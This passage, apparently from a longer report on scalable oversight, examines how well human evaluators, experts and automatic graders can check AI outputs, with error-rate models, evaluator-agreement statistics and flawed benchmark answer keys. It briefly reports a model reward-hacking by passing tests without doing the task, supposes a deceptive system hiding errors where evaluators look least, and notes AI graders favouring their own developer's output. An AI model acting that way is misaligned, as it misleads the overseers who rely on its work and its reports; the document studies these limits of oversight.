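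Checking every part of an AI system's work can take longer than the system took to produce it. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had people with mathematical training, most of them with advanced degrees, grade 200 solutions that AI models had written to olympiad problems. A solution counted as right only if every step was correct and properly justified. The grading took over 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or about two and a half hours per solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models, took up to 15 minutes to write a solution. A person may well find it easier to check such a proof than to come up with it, but that matters less when an AI system writes the proof.

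### Training where checking is cheap

Wei's "verifier's law" is the claim that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make training easier: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's real quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passed or failed. A ten-year economic plan, for example, meets none of these conditions. When a task does meet them, a model can make a huge number of attempts and learn a lot from each. Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, and that its abilities will be uneven as a result.

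Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Experience at Anthropic, where Leike had since moved, gives Wei's claim some independent support. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", where good work is difficult to define and judge, although his team's research on scalable oversight focused on them for much of 2025. He says they don't really know why, but their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they have labels for don't benefit from reasoning, which is a different explanation from Wei's.

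Developers use cheap checks in *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*. The model attempts a mathematics problem, a program compares its final answer with a stored one, and training makes successful attempts more likely. No person reads the attempts, and there is no reward model that could reproduce an evaluator's mistakes. In the cost formula from the previous section, the hours per judgement, h, fall almost to zero, and the human labour moves into the fixed cost, F, which the developer can spread over millions of attempts.

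That fixed labour can be substantial, because someone has to write the problems and answers, or the tests, before training starts. Sometimes a program can also do part of this work. *RLVE* (2025) describes sudoku training in which a program fills a grid correctly, blanks out some cells to make a puzzle, and checks the model's attempt against the rules. The program never has to solve a puzzle, so it could in principle be used to train a model on puzzles that no person can solve. People still have to design each environment.

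People also have to make sure that the check measures what they want. Leike reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, "loves hacking test cases", meaning it found ways to pass tests without doing the task properly. Answer keys can also miss faulty work, because a model can reach the right final answer through wrong reasoning, as Pandit and colleagues note. For work without an answer key, Leike suggests that researchers write a list of criteria, train a model against it, see how the model exploits it, and refine the list until it is hard to cheat. Each round requires people who can recognise cheating. Automatic rewards therefore save the most human labour on tasks that were already easy to check, leaving evaluators with work that is harder on average.

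### How length changes the odds

A simple model shows why long outputs are harder to supervise even if no single step gets harder to check. Suppose an output has n steps, each wrong with probability e, and any wrong step makes the whole output wrong. The evaluator catches each wrong step with probability d, the catch rate, and never flags a correct one.

The evaluator accepts the output if they catch nothing. For one step, the chance of catching an error is e × d, so the chance of getting through all n steps without a catch is (1 − ed)^n. The chance that the output is entirely right is (1 − e)^n, and the evaluator accepts all such outputs. Dividing the second number by the first gives the share of accepted outputs that are right, so

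share of accepted outputs that are wrong = 1 − ((1 − e) / (1 − ed))^n

| Steps | Error rate per step | Catch rate | Outputs entirely right | Outputs accepted | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 80% | 90.4% | 92.3% | 2.0% |
| 200 | 1% | 80% | 13.4% | 20.1% | 33.2% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 80% | 81.9% | 85.2% | 3.9% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 20% | 81.9% | 96.1% | 14.8% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 80% | 13.5% | 20.2% | 33.0% |
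| 2,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 13.5% | 67.0% | 79.8% |

The evaluator's mistakes hardly matter with ten steps, but with 200 steps the same evaluator checking the same system accepts only a fifth of the outputs, and a third of those accepted are wrong. The developer therefore pays for about five reviews per accepted output.

A more capable system makes fewer errors, so the work people accept from it can improve even if the remaining errors are much harder to catch. In a 200-step task, if the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong drops from 33% to 3.9%. The remaining errors may be subtler, but even if the catch rate falls from 80% to 20%, the share is 14.8%. Accepting everything unread at this lower error rate would give 18.1%.

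The gain holds only if tasks stay the same length. People tend to give more capable systems longer tasks, and at 2,000 steps the extra length cancels the tenfold improvement in the error rate. With the lower catch rate, four in five accepted outputs are wrong. That share depends roughly on n × e × (1 − d), the average number of errors per output that the evaluator would miss. A better system has a lower error rate e, but the catch rate d does not necessarily rise, even if the system checks its own work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to solve problems better did not by itself make it better at checking its solutions to the same problems.

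The formula assumes that errors occur independently and that the evaluator's chance of catching one doesn't depend on which others they caught or missed. Real errors tend to cluster, since a step that builds on a mistake is usually wrong too. The solutions in *Hard2Verify* averaged 9.3 steps, and 58% of steps were correct. If errors were independent, fewer than 1% of solutions of that length would be entirely correct. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest share of correct steps of the three models tested, yet 4 of its 72 solutions, or nearly 6%, were entirely correct. For a given error rate per step, clustering leaves fewer wrong outputs, so the formula can be too pessimistic.

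A second evaluator helps less if it has the same blind spots as the first. Suppose a second evaluator with the same 80% catch rate checks the 200-step outputs of the system with a 1% error rate. If the two miss errors independently, together they catch 96% of them, and the share of accepted outputs that are wrong falls from 33% to 7.8%. If both miss the same errors because neither knows the subject, the share stays at 33%. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* raised this concern about research done by a single AI model or a few closely related ones. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, but closely related models may make the same mistakes and fail to catch them in each other's work.

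The catch rate can also change with length or with the system's behaviour. An evaluator may be less attentive at step 180 than at step 5, and a system that is trying to deceive will put its errors where the evaluator is least likely to look. Two steps that are each fine alone may create a security hole together, which an evaluator who checks steps one by one will miss. False alarms also accumulate, so if the evaluator wrongly objects to 1% of correct steps, only 13% of flawless 200-step outputs get through.

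## What evaluators without expertise miss

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) examined AI models' answers to medical exam questions. Fourteen answers contained medical terms that do not exist, and four misused real ones. A doctor would probably notice an invented term, but to a reader without medical training it looks like any other unfamiliar medical term.

That reader may still have to record a label without knowing whether a claim is true. Looking it up takes time they may not be paid for, and understanding what they find may require training they lack. So they judge instead whether the text looks like the work of somebody who knows the subject, which is easier. They can see the answer's length, fluency, confident or hesitant tone, formatting, and any citations.

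Judging a text's accuracy by its fluency is fairly sensible when a person wrote it, because people usually write more fluently about subjects they have studied. But language models write fluently about almost everything. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), people checked model outputs for errors, and fewer than 1% of the outputs had faulty grammar or spelling, so good grammar could hardly help anyone identify the accurate ones.

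Citations are easy to see but slow to check, since the evaluator has to find the source and work out whether it supports the claim. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) lists invented citations among the warning signs that experts notice, along with inconsistencies and failures to combine sources properly. The paper also cites a survey by van der Lee and colleagues, which found that only 28% of studies in which people evaluated machine-written text used experts in the subject.

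### Experts and crowd workers on the same material

Several studies have given the same material to experts and to crowd workers, people who sign up online for short paid tasks. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), both groups labelled replies to people seeking emotional support. In 48% of the conversations where the median expert found a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding, while no two experts split that way. Four crowd workers read one reply in four different ways, ranging from "validating emotions" to "dismissing emotions". The 48% overstates how often the crowd as a whole was wrong, because one outlying label is enough for a conversation to count. But a developer who buys only one label per reply can't tell whether that label is an outlier.

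Crowd workers can also rank answers correctly but score them too generously. *Risks and NLP Design* (2024) had crowd workers and experts judge answers to questions about step-by-step instructions, with some answers written by GPT-3 and some by people.

| Share of answers given the top satisfaction score | GPT-3's answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| Experts | 53.8% | 40.0% |

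Both groups put GPT-3 ahead, so a developer who only wanted to know which source was better could have relied on either. But a developer deciding whether the answers were good enough to publish would have concluded that nearly all of them were from the crowd's ratings, and about half from the experts' ratings. GPT-3 is a very old system. Experts find less to object to in newer models' answers, though the remaining problems may be harder to see.

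Evaluators who say they have relevant expertise don't always have it. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" in a passage referred to one person or several. Among native English speakers on Prolific, a recruitment site, those who said they had expertise in English language scored 68.5%, and those who didn't scored 69.0%. Local students, for whom English was a second language, scored 80.8%. The paper suggests that Prolific's description of the expertise category probably didn't make clear that it meant linguistics.

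The students may also have taken more care. Crowd workers tend to differ from experts in pay, time and attention as well as in knowledge, and most of these comparisons can't separate the effects of these differences.

*SuperGPQA* (2025), a test with questions from 285 graduate disciplines, first relied on non-expert crowd workers to find credible sources of questions, and spent a significant part of its early funding on questions it couldn't use. Exercise websites sometimes describe unreliable answers as verified, and people outside the field have little else to judge them by. *SuperGPQA* then let only experts choose sources, and had them supply screenshots so that inspectors could check the choices quickly.

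### Confident answers with more errors

Hosking and colleagues tested whether an answer's tone changes how many errors people find in it. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. Each model had a hidden instruction to write in a particular style, such as "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowd workers, who were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures exclude answers in which the model refused the task.

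| Style of answer | Crowd workers found a factual error in | The researchers found one in | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is roughly the share of errors the crowd workers caught, assuming every error they marked was real. If some were false alarms, the true share is lower. Judging by the crowd workers' marks, the assertive answers were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, the reverse of what the researchers found.

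The crowd's part of this result is better supported than the researchers' part. The 300 examples were spread over five styles, about 60 each, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. Hosking and colleagues also knew what they were looking for, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Cautious answers may have contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. None of this explains why the crowd missed about four in five of the errors in ordinary answers and even more in assertive ones.

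Complex language did not have the same effect. Another pair of instructions was for either simple or complex language. The crowd found factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%. The crowd's slight preference for complex answers was therefore, if anything, justified.

The topics were ordinary, so many of the evaluators could probably have found more errors with more time. They earned 60 pence for checking two answers for a list of error types, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because in a related experiment the researchers sometimes replaced one answer in a pair with one written for a different prompt, and people rated the replacement lower more than 97% of the time.

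Those swapped answers also showed that people's impression of one quality can affect their judgement of others. An answer about the wrong product is irrelevant, but the swap doesn't change whether its facts are true. Crowd workers still marked more factual errors in the swapped answers, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly decide whether an answer is good or bad and then find errors to match.

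An overall score hides factual errors even when somebody has noticed them. One group of crowd workers marked errors in 900 outputs while another rated the same outputs from one to five. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. People also preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that AI models checking medical answers for errors caught fewer of them in longer answers, although the correlation was weak.

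### Learning the style without the facts

Developers can train a model to sound knowledgeable without giving it the knowledge. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) did this unintentionally in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, when they trained LLaMA, a freely available model, on a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Other teams had used this method and claimed to have nearly matched ChatGPT at little cost. Gudibande and colleagues showed 71 crowd workers pairs of answers to 255 prompts, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, without saying which was which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

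The researchers were surprised by how good the imitation model's answers looked, and then ran tests with answer keys. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the original LLaMA with 13 billion parameters scored 20, the version trained to imitate ChatGPT scored 15, and ChatGPT scored 31. Imitation had made the model slightly worse at facts while teaching it how ChatGPT's answers look. When ChatGPT used a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of the original model's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 98% for both that imitation model and ChatGPT.

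One of the published examples asks how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older way of training a system by trial and error. ChatGPT and the imitation model both open with an overview, list the differences and close with a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the imitation model's is completely wrong, but someone who has never studied reinforcement learning would have very little reason to prefer one to the other.

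The 255 prompts did not come from Natural Questions, so the model's lower score there doesn't prove that the evaluators misjudged any particular answer. Style matters a lot in a poem or a list of ideas, and the imitation model may have deserved its ratings on those requests. But the study does show that a model can lose factual knowledge while people rate it close to a much better one. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that evaluation increasingly needs experts and harder prompts. They also tried GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings.

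### Half an hour with the web

In both of these experiments, people worked quickly for modest pay. David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues gave non-experts much better conditions when they built GPQA ("graduate-level Google-proof Q&A"), a set of science questions. They built it for research on scalable oversight and, according to *Safetywashing* (2024), hoped it would help people get truthful information from systems more capable than themselves.

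According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option multiple-choice questions and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web. Other experts, who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field, then answered them. Highly skilled people from outside the field also answered them, with unrestricted web access, and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

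The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in hindsight. The non-experts answered 34% correctly. Guessing gives 25%, so the non-experts did about as well as people who know the answers to 12% of the questions and guess the rest. By the same calculation, the experts' 65% corresponds to knowing 53%. If three non-experts tried every question, they spent more than 670 hours in total.

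Developers mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page explains that the expert validators answered these correctly and that no more than one of three non-experts did. Choosing questions that experts answered correctly makes the answer keys more trustworthy. It also means that the human scores for the full set, 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, don't apply to Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page still prints them beside models' Diamond scores.

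GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI had recorded 95.45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and had stopped testing new models because the scores no longer separated them. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated".

A non-expert would be little use for supervising one of these models on Diamond. Suppose the model is right 96% of the time and the non-expert, working alone, is right a third of the time, which is the most the selection rule allows. Suppose also that the non-expert's wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options and are independent of the model's mistakes. The two would then disagree on about 67% of the questions, and the model would be wrong on 4.6% of those. Since the model is wrong on 4% of all questions, the developer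 would learn almost nothing from a disagreement. Using the non-expert's answers instead of the model's would lower accuracy from 96% to 33%.

Unlike this imaginary evaluator, real evaluators can read a model's explanation of its answer and may find a mistake in it. In an explanation of a chemistry problem, anybody could find an arithmetic slip, but a non-expert may miss a false claim about a reaction that is stated with confidence. GPQA's questions are also deliberately hard to look up. Most of what people ask a chatbot is easier to look up, so non-experts' 34% score on GPQA is a poor guide to how they do on ordinary requests.

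Models now get close to the top score on tests of this kind, so Epoch AI suggests several replacements, including work with no short right-or-wrong answer. It recommends using settings where people already judge each other's work, such as the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions. Answer keys had made evaluators unnecessary, but work like this would need them again, and they would have to be experts.

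### Why more non-experts may not help

A developer who can't afford experts might hire several non-experts per item and take a majority vote. This works if each of them is right more often than not. For three evaluators who judge a yes-or-no question independently, each with probability p of being right, the majority is right if all three are or if exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

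If three evaluators judge independently and each is right with probability p, their majority vote is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). With p = 0.7 this is 0.343 + 0.441, or about 78%, so the vote is more accurate than any one evaluator. With p = 0.4 it is 0.064 + 0.288, or about 35%, which is worse than asking one person. Larger panels make the vote even more accurate in the first case and even less accurate in the second.

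| Chance that each evaluator is right | 1 evaluator | 3 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 70% | 78% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 40% on every question | 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| 90% on six questions in ten, 40% on the rest | 70% | 72% | 70% | 61% |

The last row is closer to real work. These evaluators are right 70% of the time on average, like those in the first row, but their mistakes cluster on questions that mislead most people. A panel of three is two percentage points more accurate than one evaluator. Adding more people barely helps on the easy questions, which the panel already gets right, and makes the panel increasingly likely to be wrong on the hard ones. A panel of 101 would do worse than one person, though a developer who looked only at the evaluators' average accuracy would expect it to be nearly perfect.

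Majority voting does not reliably correct errors caused by a misleading surface cue, such as a confident tone, because every evaluator sees the same cue. Hosking and colleagues took the most common verdict from up to four labels per answer, and the crowd still missed most of the factual errors. Gudibande and colleagues took the majority of three, and the crowd still rated a less knowledgeable model highly. GPQA Diamond excludes any question that at least two of its three non-experts answered correctly, so a majority never chose the right answer because of this selection rule. Still, the full set of 448 questions contained at least 198 that most of the non-experts failed to answer correctly.

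One voting rule is meant to recover the right answer when only a minority of evaluators know it. Each evaluator answers the question and predicts how the others will answer, and the rule selects the answer that turns out more popular than predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most others to say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted and the rule selects it. This requires a few people who know the answer and also know that others get it wrong, so the rule doesn't help if, for example, nobody on the panel can tell that a medical term is invented.

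### What non-experts judge well

Non-experts can do about as well as experts when everything needed for the judgement is on the page. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, crowd workers' chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.94 on whether a model had refused a request, compared with 0.64 on factual errors. In the second experiment, crowd workers and researchers each found that 14.6% of the cautious answers went off topic or included something irrelevant. The two groups may not have marked the same answers, but the crowd was not systematically too lenient with cautious answers on this kind of error, whereas it was on factual errors.

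The intended reader is a better judge than an expert of whether an answer suits their level of expertise. *ExPerT* (2026) asked 16 people to rate answers to questions they had submitted earlier in chemistry, computer science or business. Their average satisfaction was 3.59 out of 5 when the model had no information about them and 4.01 when it had their self-reported level of expertise. A chemistry professor could check the chemistry answers for mistakes but would have to guess whether a particular student found them too elementary. The ratings don't show whether the answers were correct, and a reader could be satisfied with an answer that misleads them.

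Expert and lay preferences can differ without either group being mistaken. For a survey on political trust, *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025) compared statements generated by a language model with statements the model had pretested. Most of the 13 experts preferred the generated version of all three questions and rated the generated text as more specific. The 238 ordinary participants were split fairly evenly. Experts in survey design are well placed to judge whether a statement measures trust in politicians. But respondents also have to understand the statement, and the experts' preference isn't evidence that the public would find the new wording clearer.

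Safety is harder to judge because people disagree about what the word covers. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor, 2023) compares labels from more than 100 crowd workers with those of trust and safety experts on 350 conversations between people and chatbots. It argues that who judges and who defines safety can change the conclusion, since the definition varies with people's identity, public opinion and how people read the law. An expert can say whether a reply breaks a written policy or gives dangerous medical advice, but members of a particular group may know more than the expert about whether it insults that group.

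## Where experts err and disagree

Researchers usually score everyone else's judgments against those of experts. But two experts judging the same work often disagree, and sometimes a whole group of experts approves something false.

### Forty-five scientists judge the reviewers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares the criticisms that human and AI reviewers made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human reviews were published with the papers, and the researchers added reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They split the reviews into 2,960 single criticisms, such as a complaint that a paper should have compared its method with an established one.

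Forty-five scientists then judged the criticisms of papers in their own fields. They marked each criticism "correct" or "not correct", rated the significance of the correct ones on three levels, and said whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those with at least some significance. For 27 papers, a second scientist independently repeated the work, so 908 criticisms have two sets of labels. The scientists spent 469 hours in total, or about seven minutes per criticism.

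For each paper, the scientists also picked the best human reviewer. They judged 92.3% of that person's criticisms correct, compared with 86.2% of GPT-5.2's and slightly fewer of the other two systems'. But the AI systems' correct criticisms were more often significant. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of the best human reviewer's and 36.2% of the worst's.

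This way of counting favours reviewers who leave out small points. The AI systems were told to raise at most five major issues, while the human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms, and listing a few typos lowered a human reviewer's score. The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI systems. When they compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the best human one 48.6% of the time.

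Human reviewers of the same paper mostly raised different problems. About 26% of one person's criticisms had a counterpart in another's review. The AI systems repeated each other much more. When one criticism was taken from each of two reviews of a paper, the two made the same point 21% of the time for AI reviews and 3% of the time for human reviews. GPT-5.4 did the matching, and the researchers adjusted the results for its error rate. One expert's list of flaws is therefore far from complete, and a second expert adds more to it than a second AI system would add to the first system's list. About a quarter of the AI systems' criticisms appeared in no human review, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers can complement human ones but shouldn't replace them.

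### How 85% agreement can be close to chance

When two scientists judged the same criticism by a human reviewer, they agreed on whether it was correct 84.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.12. Another chance-corrected measure, Gwet's AC1, was 0.81. On a widely used scale, 0.12 counts as "slight" agreement and 0.81 as "almost perfect", yet both numbers describe the same 568 criticisms. The published totals imply these counts:

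| Verdicts of the two scientists | Criticisms |
|---|---|
| Both "correct" | 470 |
| One "correct", one "not correct" | 87 |
| Both "not correct" | 11 |

Of the 1,136 individual verdicts, 1,027 were "correct", or 90.4%. To work out chance agreement, kappa assumes that both scientists hand out verdicts at these rates without looking at the criticism:

chance agreement = 0.904² + 0.096² = 0.827

kappa = (0.847 − 0.827) / (1 − 0.827) = 0.12

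Two people who each said "correct" at random nine times in ten would agree about 83% of the time, so 85% agreement is barely better than chance.

AC1 uses the same formula with a different chance term. It treats a lopsided mix of verdicts as a sign that the evaluators were not guessing, and so assumes that little of their agreement came from luck:

chance agreement = 2 × 0.904 × 0.096 = 0.173

AC1 = (0.847 − 0.173) / (1 − 0.173) = 0.81

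If raw agreement stays at 84.7% and only the mix of verdicts changes, the two measures start out equal and then move apart.

| Share of verdicts that are "correct" | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| 90.4% | 0.12 | 0.81 |

Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because of this well-known problem with kappa, and they conclude that judgements of correctness are largely stable from one scientist to another. That is true of most labels, but evaluators often need to find the errors, and a simpler count is more useful for that. The scientists gave 109 verdicts of "not correct" on human reviewers' criticisms, and the other scientist judging the same criticism agreed with only 22 of them, or 20%. Chance alone would give about 10%.

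The scientists agreed much more about the AI systems' mistakes than about the human reviewers'. Raw agreement (87.6%) and AC1 (0.84) were only slightly higher than for human criticisms, but kappa was 0.47, and when one scientist rejected an AI criticism, the second agreed 54% of the time. One likely reason is that AI reviewers often complained that a paper lacked something it contained, a dispute anyone can settle by finding the passage.

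The 77% agreement between the two NeurIPS committees also looks weaker when only accepted papers are counted. According to Kim and colleagues, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

### Why experts disagree

Experts sometimes disagree because they are applying different standards. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, imagines a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One evaluator accepts the answer because the rules are accurate, and another rejects it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. Both describe the answer correctly, but nobody has told them whether to penalize omissions.

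The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study had a similar problem. They were told to choose "correct" only if every aspect of a criticism's main point was both correct and clearly stated, and "not correct" if they had any slight doubt. A true but vaguely worded criticism could therefore get either verdict, depending on how strict the scientist was. The researchers held no training session where the scientists could compare their standards. Hiring more evaluators under the same instructions would measure this disagreement more precisely but not reduce it. Clearer instructions and a practice round would have taken little time compared with the 469 hours of expert work, so this kind of disagreement is probably the easiest to reduce.

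Experts can also lack knowledge of a neighbouring speciality. A GPT-5.2 review included the objection that a particle physics paper gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The scientist who judged this objection agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps such information internally and does not expect authors to publish it. A biologist might well have called the same objection serious. In their comments on the AI reviews, scientists complained most often about ignorance of a field's customs (54 of 260 complaints). Paying for the right specialist helps, provided that one exists and has time.

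Another physicist might know CERN's custom but still think the laboratory should publish more, and so call the objection significant. Differences like this probably explain part of why scientists chose the same one of three significance levels only 59.9% of the time. Paying more experts can show how many take each side, but not which side is right. Tallam gives the example of a customer service bot that could either offer a refund at once or suggest troubleshooting first. She argues that the company should set a policy rather than leave the choice to a majority vote among contractors.

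Other disagreements come from plain mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 claimed that a paper on air quality had failed to correct for a known bias in climate models. The scientist judging the claim pointed to lines 489–496, where the paper describes the correction. An evaluator who skimmed the paper could easily have accepted the claim. A developer can pay for longer reading time, a second evaluator and a discussion of split verdicts, all of which can catch errors like this.

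Outsiders often can't tell which of these causes led evaluators to disagree, or whether they disagreed much at all. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long texts. More than half did not report whether their evaluators agreed, and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disagreements.

### Wrong answers in expert-written tests

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that specialists around the world wrote to test AI models. The organisers first rejected any question that leading AI models could answer. Reviewers with graduate-level training then commented on the remaining questions, and the organisers and other experts approved the final set. After publication, the organisers asked the public to report problems, and Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, offered rewards for finding major errors.

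In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The audit concluded that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 questions without images and used both an AI literature-search system and independent experts. Published research supported about half of the official answers and contradicted about 30%, and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

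The exam's makers revised their paper that September and reported an error rate of 18% from their own checks, so experts disagree on whether the figure is closer to 18% or 29%. An answer that contradicts the published literature may still be right, because a specialist may know of newer results or of a mistake in the literature. By either estimate, the test contained many bad answers despite several rounds of review. The Decoder notes that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

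Ríos traces the errors to the rule that a question qualified only if the AI models got it wrong. A model that answers correctly seems to fail when the answer key is wrong, so the rule keeps nearly all of the faulty questions while discarding many of the sound ones. If 5% of submitted questions had a wrong key and the models never happened to give the same wrong answer, the rule would keep all of those faulty questions, and they would make up more than 5% of the questions that remained.

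| Sound questions that the models can answer | Wrong keys among the questions that remain |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 51% |

The experts in this example are equally careful in every row. The answer key gets worse only because the models improve, so anyone who selects questions this way has to check the answers more thoroughly with each generation of models.

FrontierMath, a collection of original problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI, also appears to contain many errors. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of these flags were valid but wanted people to check them before it published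 corrected scores.

The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page, the update addressed errors in 42% of problems. Systems-analysis.ru, a reference site, reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The 42% includes problems with any kind of error addressed in the update, so it is not necessarily the share with wrong answers.

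Errors in an answer key limit the score a good model can get. If 18% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 82%, and to score higher it would have to repeat the experts' mistakes. A developer who read that score as an 18% failure rate would blame the model for errors in the key. Faulty tests in coding benchmarks can also reject correct programs.

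### When experts are the standard for an automatic grader

Most professional work has no answer key, so *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, relied on professionals' preferences. Graders from the relevant occupation saw a model's work and a human expert's work without labels and said which was better, or declared a tie. OpenAI scored a preference for the model as 1, a preference for the human as 0 and a tie as 0.5, then measured how closely two graders agreed:

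agreement = 1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|

Two graders get no credit for agreement if they prefer different pieces of work, and half credit if only one of them declares a tie. Average agreement was 70.8%. Two graders choosing at random would average 50% if they never declared ties, or about 56% if they chose all three verdicts equally often. The professionals were therefore less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement, despite years of experience and plenty of time.

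Graders in *GDPval* agreed most about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a human's and less likely to win. Agreement fell as models approached human quality, partly because graders agree less often by chance when their verdicts are more evenly split. Two graders who choose at random, but each pick the human's work 90% of the time, will agree on 82% of cases, compared with 50% if they each pick it half the time. *GDPval* reports no chance-corrected figure because it considers the usual statistics less suitable for scores with a middle value, although weighted versions of kappa exist for such scores. Graders may also find it harder to choose between two good reports than between a good one and a bad one, but the raw figures can't separate this effect from the drop in chance agreement.

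OpenAI built an automatic grader from GPT-5 to save experts' time. It agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time, while they agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. A perfect grader could agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other, because only one person's mistakes would cause disagreement instead of two people's.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every comparison has one right verdict, there are no ties, and each expert gives the right verdict with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

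q² + (1 − q)² = 0.708, so q is about 0.82

In this model, each expert is right 82% of the time. A grader that was always right would therefore agree with an expert 82% of the time, which is the true ceiling on agreement. A grader with 65.7% agreement would be right about 74% of the time, so a five-point gap in agreement between the grader and the experts becomes an eight-point gap in accuracy.

The ceiling matters most when a developer tries to improve the grader. Above a certain point, the grader can't raise its score by being right more often, because its remaining disagreements with the experts are the experts' mistakes. If experts share a bias, such as a preference for attractive formatting, a grader that copies the bias will score higher than one that doesn't. Where experts have different tastes, there is no right verdict, and a grader can at best predict what most of them will prefer.

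The automatic grader's agreement with experts fell below its average when it judged work by OpenAI's more capable models, which fits earlier evidence that AI models tend to favour their own output. A developer that uses its own model as a grader could therefore overrate its newest system. *GDPval* still recommends human experts as the main method of evaluation.

### Why people miss rare errors

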